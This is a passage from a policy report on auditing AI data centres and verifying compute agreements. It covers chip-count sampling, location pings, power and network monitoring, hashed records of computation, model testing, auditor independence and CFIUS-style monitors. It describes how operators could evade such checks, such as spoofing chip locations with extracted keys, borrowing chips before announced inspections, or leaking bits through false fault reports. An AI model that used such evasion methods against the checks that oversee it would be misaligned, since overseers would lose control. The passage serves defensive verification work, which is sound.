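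The security reasons for keeping customers' names confidential have become stronger since the attacks of March 2026. EnterpriseAM reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they struck an Amazon data centre in Bahrain because it "played a key role in providing intelligence to the US military". A public list of tenants could therefore help an enemy choose its next target, even if the list was inaccurate. This is a good argument against publishing the names of sensitive customers alongside building addresses, but it hardly applies to disclosing them to a regulator that keeps its files secure.

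Some tenants want to hide their work from the host state too. Estonia keeps copies of its core government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre that Luxembourg's officials can't enter without Estonian approval. But Estonia is publicly known to be the tenant, and a customer check needs only the tenant's identity. A state or company can disclose that it is the customer without revealing what it stores or computes.

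Disclosure to a regulator alone works badly when the regulator's government has an interest in what is disclosed. Democratic lawmakers have questioned whether the Emirati stake in the Trump family's venture influenced the chip approvals. They can't judge whether G42 got unusually lenient terms unless they see the terms, and BIS answers to the president whose decisions they are questioning. A legislative committee that reads the licences in confidence would be a better check, although committees leak and their members have their own political motives.

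A reasonable division might look like this:

| Information | Regulator | Legislative committee, in confidence | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners and lenders | All of them, with any special rights | The same | Larger holders, and any stake that a foreign state controls |
| Customers | Names, ultimate parents and amount of computing power | Totals by country, with names on request | Totals by country, published after a delay |
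| Promises between partners | Full text | Full text | Text without prices or details of site security |

Public disclosure helps detect false statements because an operator's employees, suppliers and rivals often know things that officials do not. If an operator publishes that it sold no computing power to companies from listed countries last year, an engineer who set up an account for one of those companies will know that the claim is false.

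## Evidence an auditor can collect at a declared data centre

Most of the evidence an auditor needs to test disclosures about owners and customers is in the data centre itself. The auditor has the best chance of collecting it at a declared site, one whose existence and purpose someone has reported to the body that checks it. Finding unreported sites is a separate problem.

Some evidence is easy to collect but proves little about what people do with the chips. The evidence that would prove more is mostly still the subject of research:

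| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Readiness in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip count | The listed chips are in the building | Who uses them, and for what | Works now, if inspectors can get in |
| Remote location check | Roughly where a chip is between visits | The exact building, and the user | Deployed product, with little public evidence on how well it resists cheating |
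| Power and network readings | How busy the chips are | Which model is running | Meters are in use; identifying the work from them is research |
| Security review | Controls exist and staff follow them | Whether a skilled attacker could get past them | Works now |
| Record of computation | Which code, data and model the chips ran | Work that never entered the record | Ordinary logs exist; proof that a hostile operator can't fake is a proposal |
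| Model test | What the tested model did in the test | Other abilities, and whether users get the same model | Works now with a cooperative developer; secure versions between rival states aren't ready |

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that inspectors could start counting chips immediately if governments let them in. The inspectors would compare the chips with a declared list and install cameras to check that none leave between visits.

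They wouldn't have to check every chip. According to Pietsch's *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025), the approvals of November 2025 were for up to 35,000 chips for each company, so 35,000 was not a joint total. Suppose G42 received all of its chips and 1% of them, or 350, have since disappeared. If an auditor picks one serial number at random, there is a 99% chance that the chip is in its place. The chance of picking *n* chips and finding all of them in place is roughly:

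> 0.99<sup>n</sup>

This falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299, so an auditor who checks about 300 chips has a 95% chance of finding at least one gap.

| Chips missing out of 35,000 | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding a gap |
|---|---|
| 350 (1%) | About 300 |
| 35 (0.1%) | About 3,000 |
| 1 | 33,250 |

The formula gives a slightly higher number of checks than needed because it allows for checking the same chip twice. Without repeats, about 2,870 checks are enough to detect 35 missing chips. An auditor can estimate the number of checks needed by dividing three by the share of missing chips they want to detect. The size of the site hardly matters, so 300 checks would also detect a 1% loss at a site with 350,000 chips.

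The parties have to decide how large a loss they need to detect. If G42's chips were B200s, 350 would be enough to cross the threshold in the new US rule on remote access. A supplier state that considers a loss of that size significant should want at least 300 checks.

If the auditor finds all 300 chips it checks, a hundred others could still be missing, though the check would very probably have revealed a loss of 350 or more. If one of the 300 is missing, the total loss could be anything from a few chips to more than 600, and the auditor would have to check more chips to narrow the range.

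The calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The inventory is complete and true. If the operator leaves the stolen chips off the list, no sample from that list will find them. The auditor should build the list from the exporter's shipping records.
- The auditor chooses the chips at random, and the operator learns the choice too late to bring in replacements.
- Every chip has the same chance of selection. It would be quicker to check five whole racks of 72 chips each, or 360 chips in total. But if the operator had filled five of the site's 486 racks with imitations, the auditor would have only about a 5% chance of picking one of them.
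- The auditor can tell a real chip from an imitation and counts a chip as missing until someone produces it. Chips do break and go away for repair, so the operator needs a way to show where those are.

### Checking location from a distance

Chips can be moved after inspectors count them. Between visits, auditors could check a chip's location with a ping. A server at a known place sends the chip a request, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres away. Measurements from several servers in different places can narrow the area.

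A slow reply proves much less, because a busy network can also cause a delay. Even a fast reply gives only an approximate location. A circle of 1,000 kilometres around Abu Dhabi includes parts of several countries, so the method is better at showing that a chip isn't in China than at showing which building it is in. Scher and Thiergart add that the result depends on the secret key, because someone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be elsewhere. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before states can rely on this method.

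Some evidence suggests that the method works in practice. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, reports demonstrations on Nvidia's H100s, and the CAIS Action Fund cites working prototypes on the same chips. Both were campaigning for a law requiring location checks, so they had reason to present the technology as ready. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* relays a Reuters report in which two sources said that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was using something similar to track its own AI chips.

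Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software now does part of this. It runs on the operator's servers, reads data about each chip and sends it to a service that Nvidia manages. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system uses this data and communication delays to assess whether chips are at authorised locations. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. According to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), Nvidia says the software already monitors more than 100,000 chips and the company will continue to check products at customers' sites after delivery.

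If Nvidia counts Core42 as a neocloud, American officials could get location data that the July exemption doesn't require. But TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain exactly how it would verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia had disclosed no penalties for companies that fail to comply.

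The operator installs the software, so a stolen chip moved to another network will probably stop reporting. A broken chip will also stop reporting. The software is therefore most useful to an auditor who has a full list of chips and can go and look for any that have stopped reporting. The auditor should also be able to get the data without going through Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in not discovering that a large customer is smuggling chips.

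### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would require some form of checking for exported AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), chairman Brian Mast said that exporters needed confidence that chips would not reach the Chinese military.

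By early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

The March text of the Chip Security Act, often described as a chip-tracking law, would allow alternatives to tracking by ping. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the list of acceptable mechanisms, which includes "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Commerce Department would choose among the options and would have up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement. According to ZDNet Korea, the department could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness.

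Rehman objects to the word "periodic" and argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because an operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move things before they arrive. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the practical point is sound. It also applies to the chip count, since an operator with a week's warning could borrow 350 chips from another site. Periodic inspections can still be unannounced, though, so the Commerce Department could require surprise visits.

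In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia among others, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, that they could track the chips. Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Trade groups also wanted companies to validate the technology "at a global deployment scale" first, which the CAIS Action Fund calls a catch-22, because nobody can test a system at that scale without deploying it. Nvidia's November announcement greatly weakens the feasibility objection, though it doesn't show how well the system withstands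 a determined smuggler.

The cost to the government looks small. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that Congress would have to approve $12 million in spending from 2026 to 2031.

The March text covers advanced chips exported to any foreign country. If the final law keeps that wording, the Commerce Department would have to require a security mechanism for American chips in the EU's gigafactories and for new shipments to G42, even though G42 is exempt from licensing. A European funder could then ask for the same location data instead of building a second system.

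### Reading power and network use

A data centre's electricity use shows how heavily its chips are being used. Fleet Intelligence records the power use of individual chips, and an auditor can compare the total with the building's meter or the utility's bills. If the firm with 10,000 chips says that half of them were idle in March, but the meter shows the halls running near full power, the firm has to explain what the chips were doing.

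Power readings alone can't show whether a data centre's chips were training a model, answering customers' requests or forecasting the weather. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify the work this way if a state were trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because an auditor could measure how much power a known job uses and look for the same pattern later. These reference measurements would need regular updates because operators change their software and hardware.

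Inspecting the network is a more promising way to check a commitment that a cluster will only answer requests and never train a large model. During training, chips constantly exchange large sets of numbers called gradients, which show how to adjust the model's weights. Answering a text request moves far less data in and out. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast links inside each group and an outside link that is fast enough for text but too slow for gradients. Such a group could still serve users but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run.

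Inspectors could check the cables and switches without seeing anyone's code. Scher and Thiergart believe this would need only small changes to existing equipment, but it is still a proposal. It would also suit only part of a gigafactory, because the EU wants these sites to train large models.

### Reviewing security controls

Most of a security review is ordinary audit work that specialists can do today. An auditor might check whether the passwords of 30 engineers who left last year still work. The auditor might also compare entry records with login records to see whether anyone logged in from a server hall without having entered the building. If the commitment names a class of attacker, the review should include a test attack.

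Software can already check whether any recent Nvidia chip is running the expected low-level software. According to Nvidia, the chip can measure this software and sign the result with a key built into the hardware. An Nvidia service then compares the measurement with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence runs this check daily or on demand on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but not on the older H100s.

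Passing a hardware attestation check is good evidence that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its low-level software. It doesn't show who logged in, or whether an engineer with proper access copied a model's weights to a laptop. To look for such copying, the auditor needs records of large outgoing transfers and of every access to the weights. The operator controls most of those records, and an insider who can copy the weights may also be able to delete the record of doing so. The operator should therefore send a copy of each log entry, as it is written, to a system that the site's own administrators can't change.

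Good weight security also makes other checks easier. If a model's weights can't leave a data centre, an auditor can cover every copy of the model by monitoring that one site. Otherwise, the auditor may miss copies held elsewhere.

### Establishing what was computed

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper that drew on interviews with 18 experts, contains the most detailed plan for checking what chips have computed. It covers work that uses thousands of chips for several months. An inspecting state has to establish that the operator described the declared work accurately and that no other large job ran on the remaining chips.

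Suppose the firm with 10,000 chips declares that a tenant used 5,000 of them for 60 days to train a model. An auditor could ask for the copies of the model that the tenant saved during training. The auditor would start from one copy, run the declared code on the declared data, and check whether this produced the next copy. If the results match for a random selection of the intervals between copies, the tenant's description of the run is probably true.

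Next, the auditor would look for undeclared work by adding up the time on the chips:

> Available: 10,000 chips × 60 days × 24 hours = 14.4 million chip-hours
>
> Declared training run: 5,000 × 60 × 24 = 7.2 million
>
> Other work that the auditor has checked: 6.7 million
>
> Unexplained: 0.5 million

The unexplained time equals about 350 chips running for the whole 60 days. If they were H100s, they could have done less than a tenth of the 10<sup>25</sup> calculations that set the AI Act's threshold. The auditor could then report that the firm did not have enough spare chip time for a secret run of that size. Power meters would help the auditor check whether the 0.5 million hours were idle.

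Both checks are difficult in practice. Chips working in parallel can add numbers in a different order each time and get slightly different results, so a repeated run may not match exactly even when the tenant is honest. A dishonest tenant could also prepare code or data designed to pass the comparison. The auditor also needs a computer for repeating the work. Inside the EU, the auditor and the operator could probably agree on one, but rival states would each suspect the other of tampering with it.

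Baker and colleagues therefore propose six layers of verification. In a full version, each could detect a violation by itself:

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are common, but proving what ran is unsolved |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data between chips and check it against the declared work | Proposal; the strongest versions need new hardware |
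| Power meters and other sensors | Sensors estimate the total computing done, and a trusted computer repeats samples of the declared work | Sensors exist, but the analysis needs research |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations through a protected channel | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for contradictions | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted communications and other sources | In use for other kinds of agreement |

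An operator that replaced the software on its chips might deceive the first layer, but the building would still draw power and the engineers would still know what they had done. The layers protect each other only if they are independent. A dishonest operator could defeat several at once if it maintains the sensors, installs the taps and chooses which engineers the inspectors meet.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that operators could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve the remaining problems. The layers that rely on people are easier to start, but they depend on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Financial rewards may encourage some of them to report. The US Senate has passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports between 10% and 30% of the resulting fines and protect them from dismissal, according to *Chips smuggling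 bill clears US Senate*. The bill covers smuggling, so a funder that wanted reports about secret training runs would need a similar scheme of its own.

### Hashed records of the work

An auditor could learn a great deal by reading everything that passes through a data centre, but the same access would let a spy steal secrets. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's 2026 working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a method based on hashes that would let rival states check each other's data centres without handing over their secrets.

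A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hashing method, nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct a long file from its hash or to make a second file with the same hash. An operator that hands over a hash today therefore reveals almost nothing about the file, but it can't swap the file for a less incriminating one next year without the auditor noticing.

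In Cankaya's design, the "prover" is the side that runs the data centre and the "verifier" is the side that wants to check it. It would work like this:

1. A request reaches the servers through a network cable, and the model's answer leaves the same way. A small device called a network tap receives a copy of all this traffic.
2. The tap calculates hashes of the traffic without interpreting its contents.
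3. The signed hashes go to the verifier. The prover receives the same hashes and recalculates them from its own copy of the traffic, to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
4. The prover keeps the original traffic, or the means to reproduce it, and writes a list of what each part contains.
5. Days or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks to have the data behind them examined.
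6. The prover puts that data into a protected set of computers inside its own facility. Each side has its own trusted computer there.
7. Both computers check that the data matches the hashes, repeat the calculation, and test whether the work obeyed the agreed rules. They might check, for example, whether the model was on an approved list.
8. The two computers compare their conclusions. If they agree, a short result leaves the building. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

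The prover fails the check if it can't produce the data or the data doesn't match its hash. If the data matches but the repeated calculation gives a different answer, the cause could be a false description or a technical fault.

The arithmetic of the chip count applies here too. If one record in a thousand hides forbidden work, a random sample of about 3,000 records has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Cankaya argues that this favours the verifier, because a cheat has to escape detection every time. Sampling works only if all traffic passes through the taps, so people still have to guard the building and inspect the cables. The examination must also be able to detect forbidden work in the sampled records.

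The design protects trade secrets mainly by keeping them in the building. Customer data, code and weights don't leave even in encrypted form, and the normal result reveals little more than that the examined records raised no concern. The prover also controls equipment that re-sends every outgoing message, which removes any information the verifier's devices might have hidden in the message's timing or light signal. The verifier's computer could still leak a small amount of information by deliberately reporting false faults, each of which could carry one bit, so the two sides would agree on a maximum number of faults.

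The complete system is still a proposal. Cankaya thinks engineers could build most of it from existing parts and add it to data centres within weeks or months, ideally for less than 1% of the cost of the hardware being monitored. Researchers have tried some components. One system, Verde, got identical results from a language model on several kinds of Nvidia chip by controlling the order of the calculations. But the draft still leaves open where the verifier's equipment would go, and it includes a request for cybersecurity experts to point out mistakes.

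Cankaya designed the system for hostile states with the best hackers in the world, and a European funder probably doesn't need all of it. A gigafactory could start with a much simpler version, using software that already exists. Every night, the operator would send the auditor a hash of that day's job records. When the auditor later asked for the records of a particular week, it could check them against the hashes to see whether anyone had changed them since. This check wouldn't show whether the records were true when the operator wrote them, which independent taps are meant to verify.

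### Too many false alarms

Automated inspection of this kind could produce more alarms than anyone can investigate. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of pieces of work a day. If it checked 2 million and wrongly flagged one in 100,000, it would raise 20 false alarms a day, or more than 7,000 a year. The cause might be a bug, a faulty memory chip or inspection software that misclassified an unusual request. An agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every false alarm as cheating. But if both sides got used to dismissing alarms as faults, a cheat could use the same excuse.

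Cankaya raises this problem and partly answers it. Engineers would test the system before anyone relied on it, to learn which false alarms are common and what causes them. The two sides would also agree in advance on a series of steps, each revealing more information, ending in a decision on whether the cause was a fault or deliberate cheating. He does not specify the details of the investigation.

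Because the records are stored, the two sides can repeat a failed check. An error in one computer's memory will probably not recur, while a false record will fail again. Mistakes in the inspection software are harder to deal with, since the same software will repeat them. The verifier could run a different program on the same data, or ask a person to examine the data inside the protected environment. Rules about a model's identity should cause fewer disputes over failed checks than rules about a user's purpose, because software can compare two sets of weights exactly but can only estimate why somebody asked a question.

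### Testing the resulting model

Someone has to test the finished model to find out what it can do, because even a perfect record of its training run doesn't show this. Developers and outside specialists already do such testing. Scher and Thiergart describe three difficulties: the testers need to have the right model, both sides need to keep their secrets, and the test has to measure what it is supposed to.

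An auditor can use hashes to check whether the model that serves users is the one that was tested. The auditor records a hash of the weights during the test and later compares it with a hash of the weights in use. If the hashes match, the weights are the same. But any update changes the hash, even one that only makes the model more polite, so the commitment has to specify which changes require a new test. The same weights can also become more capable when a developer connects them to new software tools. Cankaya's sample rules for an international agreement therefore require developers to report this surrounding software as well as the model.

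Protecting both sides' secrets during testing is harder. The developer doesn't want to hand over the weights, and the testers don't want to reveal their questions, because the developer could train the model to pass. Scher and Thiergart suggest a "trusted execution environment", a protected area of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Nvidia sells chips with a version of this, called Confidential Computing. It may be good enough for a funder and a company that broadly trust each other, but Scher and Thiergart warn that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state.

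The third difficulty is that test results can be hard to interpret, even with perfect hardware. If a model fails to give useful help with a biological weapon in a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. Scher and Thiergart say the science of these tests is at an early stage. An auditor can confirm that the right model was tested and that the result was below the agreed limit, but the people who chose the test have to judge whether a model below that limit is safe.

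## Who can act as auditor

Anyone who judges a model test or a site's logs needs independence, competence, access to evidence, and permission to handle secrets. Auditors are independent if reporting a bad finding would not harm them. They are competent if they can tell a real chip from an imitation, or a demanding model test from a lenient one. They have access if they can reach the evidence in practice as well as in law. A company can share trade secrets under a confidentiality agreement, but only a government can clear someone to see state secrets, and governments seldom clear foreigners.

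Auditors who are both expert and independent are hard to find, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models own shares in the companies that make them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of leading AI companies, would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit. Other members of the team could keep their shares if they disclosed them, because a stricter rule might leave too few experts.

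### Six candidates

None of the usual candidates has all four qualities:

| Candidate | Independence | Competence | Access | Secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's own inspectors | Weak, because the funder wants the site to open | Good on contracts and machines, weaker on models | Whatever the contract gives | Trade secrets, and some of their own state's secrets |
| Public audit office | Strong | Good on money and procedures; borrows AI experts | Strong over public bodies, patchy over private tenants | Its own state's secrets |
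| Government AI security institute | Independent of developers but not of its own government | Strong on models, weaker on buildings | Mostly by agreement with developers | Its own state's secrets |
| Commercial auditor | Depends on who chooses and pays | Strong if several specialist firms combine | Whatever the contract gives | Trade secrets; state secrets only with a clearance |
| Supplier-state officials | Independent of the operator, but their government may want the sale | Strong on chips and export rules | Licence terms and the host state's consent | The host state will hide its own |
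| Joint international team | Members watch one another | Potentially excellent | Needs an agreement between governments | Hardest of all |

Public audit offices have the best claim to independence. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, reviewed how officials enforce security agreements with foreign investors. GAO's *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024) made five recommendations to the Treasury, which accepted them. But the audit took 16 months, long enough for an operator to move many chips. The Treasury also influenced what the public could read about its own audit, because GAO left out material the Treasury identified as sensitive, including how many people each department had assigned to monitoring.

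Government AI security institutes know much more about models. According to Brundage and colleagues, the British and American institutes have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But in a state-funded project, such an institute may belong to the government that is paying. The EU's AI Office, for example, is part of the Commission, which launched the gigafactories.

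Brundage and colleagues would leave most audits to private organisations under public supervision. They argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough experts, and that no single institution should have too much power over AI. The argument about power is especially strong when the government owns the data centre. But several of the paper's authors work for organisations that assess AI, such as METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which might well get some of the auditing work.

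Private auditors can also become financially dependent on their clients. Brundage and colleagues point out that other professions often treat it as a threat to independence when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that audited all seven gigafactories for equal fees, and did no other work, would get about 14% of its fees from each. If the EU paid for the audits instead, all of the firm's income would come from one public buyer that wanted the projects to succeed.

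The practical choice is a mixed team with one lead auditor responsible for the whole report. For a gigafactory, a national audit office could appoint the team and an AI institute could lend model testers. A security firm could run test attacks on the site, and someone with security clearance from the host state could inspect any halls used for defence work.

### When the auditor's employer promoted the project

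EuroHPC JU chooses the gigafactory consortia, buys their computing time and will audit their equipment. The US Commerce Department announced the Abu Dhabi campus, and one of its bureaus, BIS, checks what happens to the chips. The inspectors in both places may be scrupulous, but they work for institutions that have publicly endorsed the projects.

Suppose a gigafactory is due to open in three weeks, and several heads of government are coming to the ceremony. The funder's inspector finds that 40 former employees of a contractor still have working passwords to the storage where tenants will keep their model weights. Engineers need two months to repair the system and make sure nobody has tampered with it. If the first chips cost €1 billion and lose their value evenly over five years, two idle months cost about €33 million.

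Everyone will notice if the site opens late, but the theft of a tenant's model weights may come to light a year later or never. An official who wants to open on time therefore has a reason to play down security problems. The official can do this without lying, by calling a password problem a "minor observation" or deciding that contractors' accounts are outside the scope of the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning of what can happen when a regulator relies too heavily on a manufacturer's own certification and commercial pressure overrides safety.

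The funder does have reasons to be strict. It knows the contract better than anyone, and a public scandal over stolen model weights would be worse than a delayed opening. An outside auditor may be too strict, because nobody will blame it for the cost of a delay and it has little reason to call a fault minor.

The parties should agree on what counts as a serious failing before the inspection. The contract could list former staff whose passwords still work as an example, and require the auditor to report any serious failing on the same day to the funder, the national audit office and every state that shares the cost. The funder could still open the site, but a named official would have to sign a statement of the reasons. While engineers repair the storage, the funder could also open part of the site to users who bring no valuable model weights.

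A fee that doesn't depend on the result helps keep an auditor independent, but the auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. A fixed appointment, for example of five years, that neither the funder nor the operator can end early because of a bad finding would reduce that worry.

### Grades of assurance

Two auditors can both report finding no problems after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show readers how much confidence a finding deserves. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain, and when they gave dates for the two highest levels in January 2026, they assumed that large investments would begin soon.

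| Level | Time and rough cost | Main evidence | What could still escape | Expected readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Model tests, company documents, a few interviews | Any deliberate concealment | Available in January 2026 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of logs, wider interviews, repeats of some company tests | Secret training runs, skilled fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
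| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, continuous monitoring, an account of all computing | Sabotaged monitoring equipment, collusion | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Several independent teams, surprise inspections, hardware checks | Methods of cheating that nobody has foreseen | Possibly late 2027 |

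An AAL-1 auditor relies largely on the company's own statements for anything the auditor can't test. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes are very high. They call AAL-4 "treaty-grade" because it should convince a rival state that expects cheating, and they have agreements between the United States and China in mind.

An EU funder and a consortium that answer to the same courts could probably accept AAL-2 for a tenant that trains frontier models. AAL-2 suits the Gulf less well because its auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, and a supplier state worries about such deception when it sends chips to a company that the host government controls.

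The levels apply to developers, so an audit of a state-funded project would also have to cover the building and its operator. Readers need to know an audit's scope as well as its level, because, as Brundage and colleagues warn, auditors may examine a company's best-behaved system and miss a riskier one. In Abu Dhabi, for example, an American tenant could pass at AAL-3 even if nobody had examined G42's own systems in the next hall.

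### Illinois, California and the White House accord

Illinois has gone furthest in making audits compulsory. Its law SB 315 will require "large frontier developers" to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, if later. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and a redacted report must be published within 30 days. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

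Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor mainly judges whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Illinois's law. Much of that law concerns the developer's own safety framework, so developers have an incentive to write the framework vaguely, much as they do under California's SB 53.

A developer is covered if it has trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and has annual revenue above $500 million, according to Cooley (2026). A medium-sized gigafactory with the computing power of 75,000 H100s could do that many calculations in about 39 days at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. But the consortium that runs it would not be covered unless it developed such a model itself. A state laboratory that trained such a model but had no revenue would not be covered either.

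Illinois law could cover an American developer that trained a model at Stargate UAE, since neither threshold depends on where the chips are. The developer's auditor could ask it for records but would have no right under that law to enter G42's building. If G42 itself crossed both thresholds, Illinois would still need a legal basis for applying the law to it, such as G42 doing business in the state. The law also excludes lawful activity of the US federal government, so it is poorly suited to auditing an American state-directed project.

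California took a different approach in 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on AI auditing, according to CIO Dive. SB 813 sets out how outside organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) analyses an earlier draft of AB 1405, whose minimum standards applied to audits under state statutes.

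The register doesn't require any developer to be audited, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California's law on frontier developers doesn't either. A European funder could still use the register by requiring its auditor to be on it, but would have to write its own rules on access and state secrets.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company will have technical controls on its models, an internal team that checks them, an external "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports. The accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu,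 2026) describes the terms as an invitation to companies to police themselves.

OpenAI and Nvidia are partners in Stargate UAE, so the accord may have some effect there. But G42 hasn't signed it. Among governments that own data centres, only the American one has, and its president signed as a sponsor, not as someone to be audited. Because the commitment includes the words "or evaluator", a company could arguably meet it by hiring specialists to test its safeguards, without letting anyone examine the data centre where the model runs.

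### Monitors under foreign-investment agreements

American officials have dealt with a similar problem for years when foreigners buy companies. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-chaired group of government departments, can allow a purchase on conditions, such as denying the new owner access to sensitive data. It had 234 such agreements and conditions in force at the end of 2025, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

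Some agreements require the company to hire an outside auditor, who examines a fixed period, or a monitor, who works with the company continuously and reports to the government. The company nominates and pays the auditor or monitor. The departments in charge can reject the nominee and comment on the work plan. GAO read a sample of 19 agreements, which may not be typical. Eight required an outside auditor or monitor, and 16 gave officials the right to inspect.

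This arrangement costs taxpayers little and lets the government reject a candidate who seems too friendly to the company. But the monitor's next client will probably be another company, which gives the monitor a reason to avoid seeming difficult. CFIUS's *Annual Report to Congress* for 2025 lists a requirement that monitors' potential conflicts of interest "do not arise or are disclosed". Disclosure helps officials decide how far to trust a report but doesn't remove the conflict.

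Officials themselves also visit companies. They arrange the visit and its agenda with the company beforehand, so these are not surprise inspections. GAO found that officials make up for gaps in their expertise by bringing Navy engineers, Army chemists or Energy Department physicists. A supplier state could bring chip designers in the same way.

Visits are also rare. CFIUS made 40 in 2025, about one for every six agreements, down from 79 in 2024. MLex (2026) points out that 2024 was an unusual peak and that the administration now prefers conditions that companies can fulfil within a set time. It also quotes Colin Costello, a former official, as saying that companies report most violations themselves. That is encouraging, but it means that the system has mainly caught violations by companies that were willing to report them.

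Few known penalties have followed. By October 2023, CFIUS had publicly reported only two for breaking security conditions:

- $1 million in 2018, for repeated breaches of a 2016 agreement, including missing security policies and inadequate reports;
- $750,000 in 2019, for failing to restrict and monitor access to protected data under a 2018 order.

Treasury officials told GAO that CFIUS had imposed more penalties in 2023 but had not yet published them. Every member had to agree to a penalty, and GAO found that the lack of a written process for reaching a decision caused delays. In April 2024 the Treasury proposed raising the basic maximum penalty from $250,000 to $5 million per violation, according to JD Supra, and tougher rules followed that November. A&O Shearman reports that officials found breaches on several visits in 2025 but that CFIUS doesn't appear to have fined anyone. Pillsbury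 cautions that the lack of published penalties doesn't prove there were none.

CFIUS deals with foreign investment in the United States, so it can't send a monitor to Abu Dhabi, but a chip agreement could copy parts of its method. One CFIUS agreement that GAO reviewed gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be a US resident with only US citizenship and be eligible for a security clearance. The UAE would be unlikely to accept such a person in its most sensitive data halls, and Washington might not trust an Emirati in the same job. The two governments could instead each appoint an officer and require both officers to sign every report. If one refused to sign, both governments would at least know which report to investigate.

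## Projects directed or concealed by a state

When two governments each keep an officer at a site, either can object to what the other reports, but a government that runs its own cluster on its own soil has no second government there to object to its reports.

A project is state-directed only if the government sets its aims and workloads as well as funding it. To test this, an auditor can ask whether the same work would continue if the government kept paying but stopped giving instructions. If it would, the government is only a funder.

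### Paying and directing

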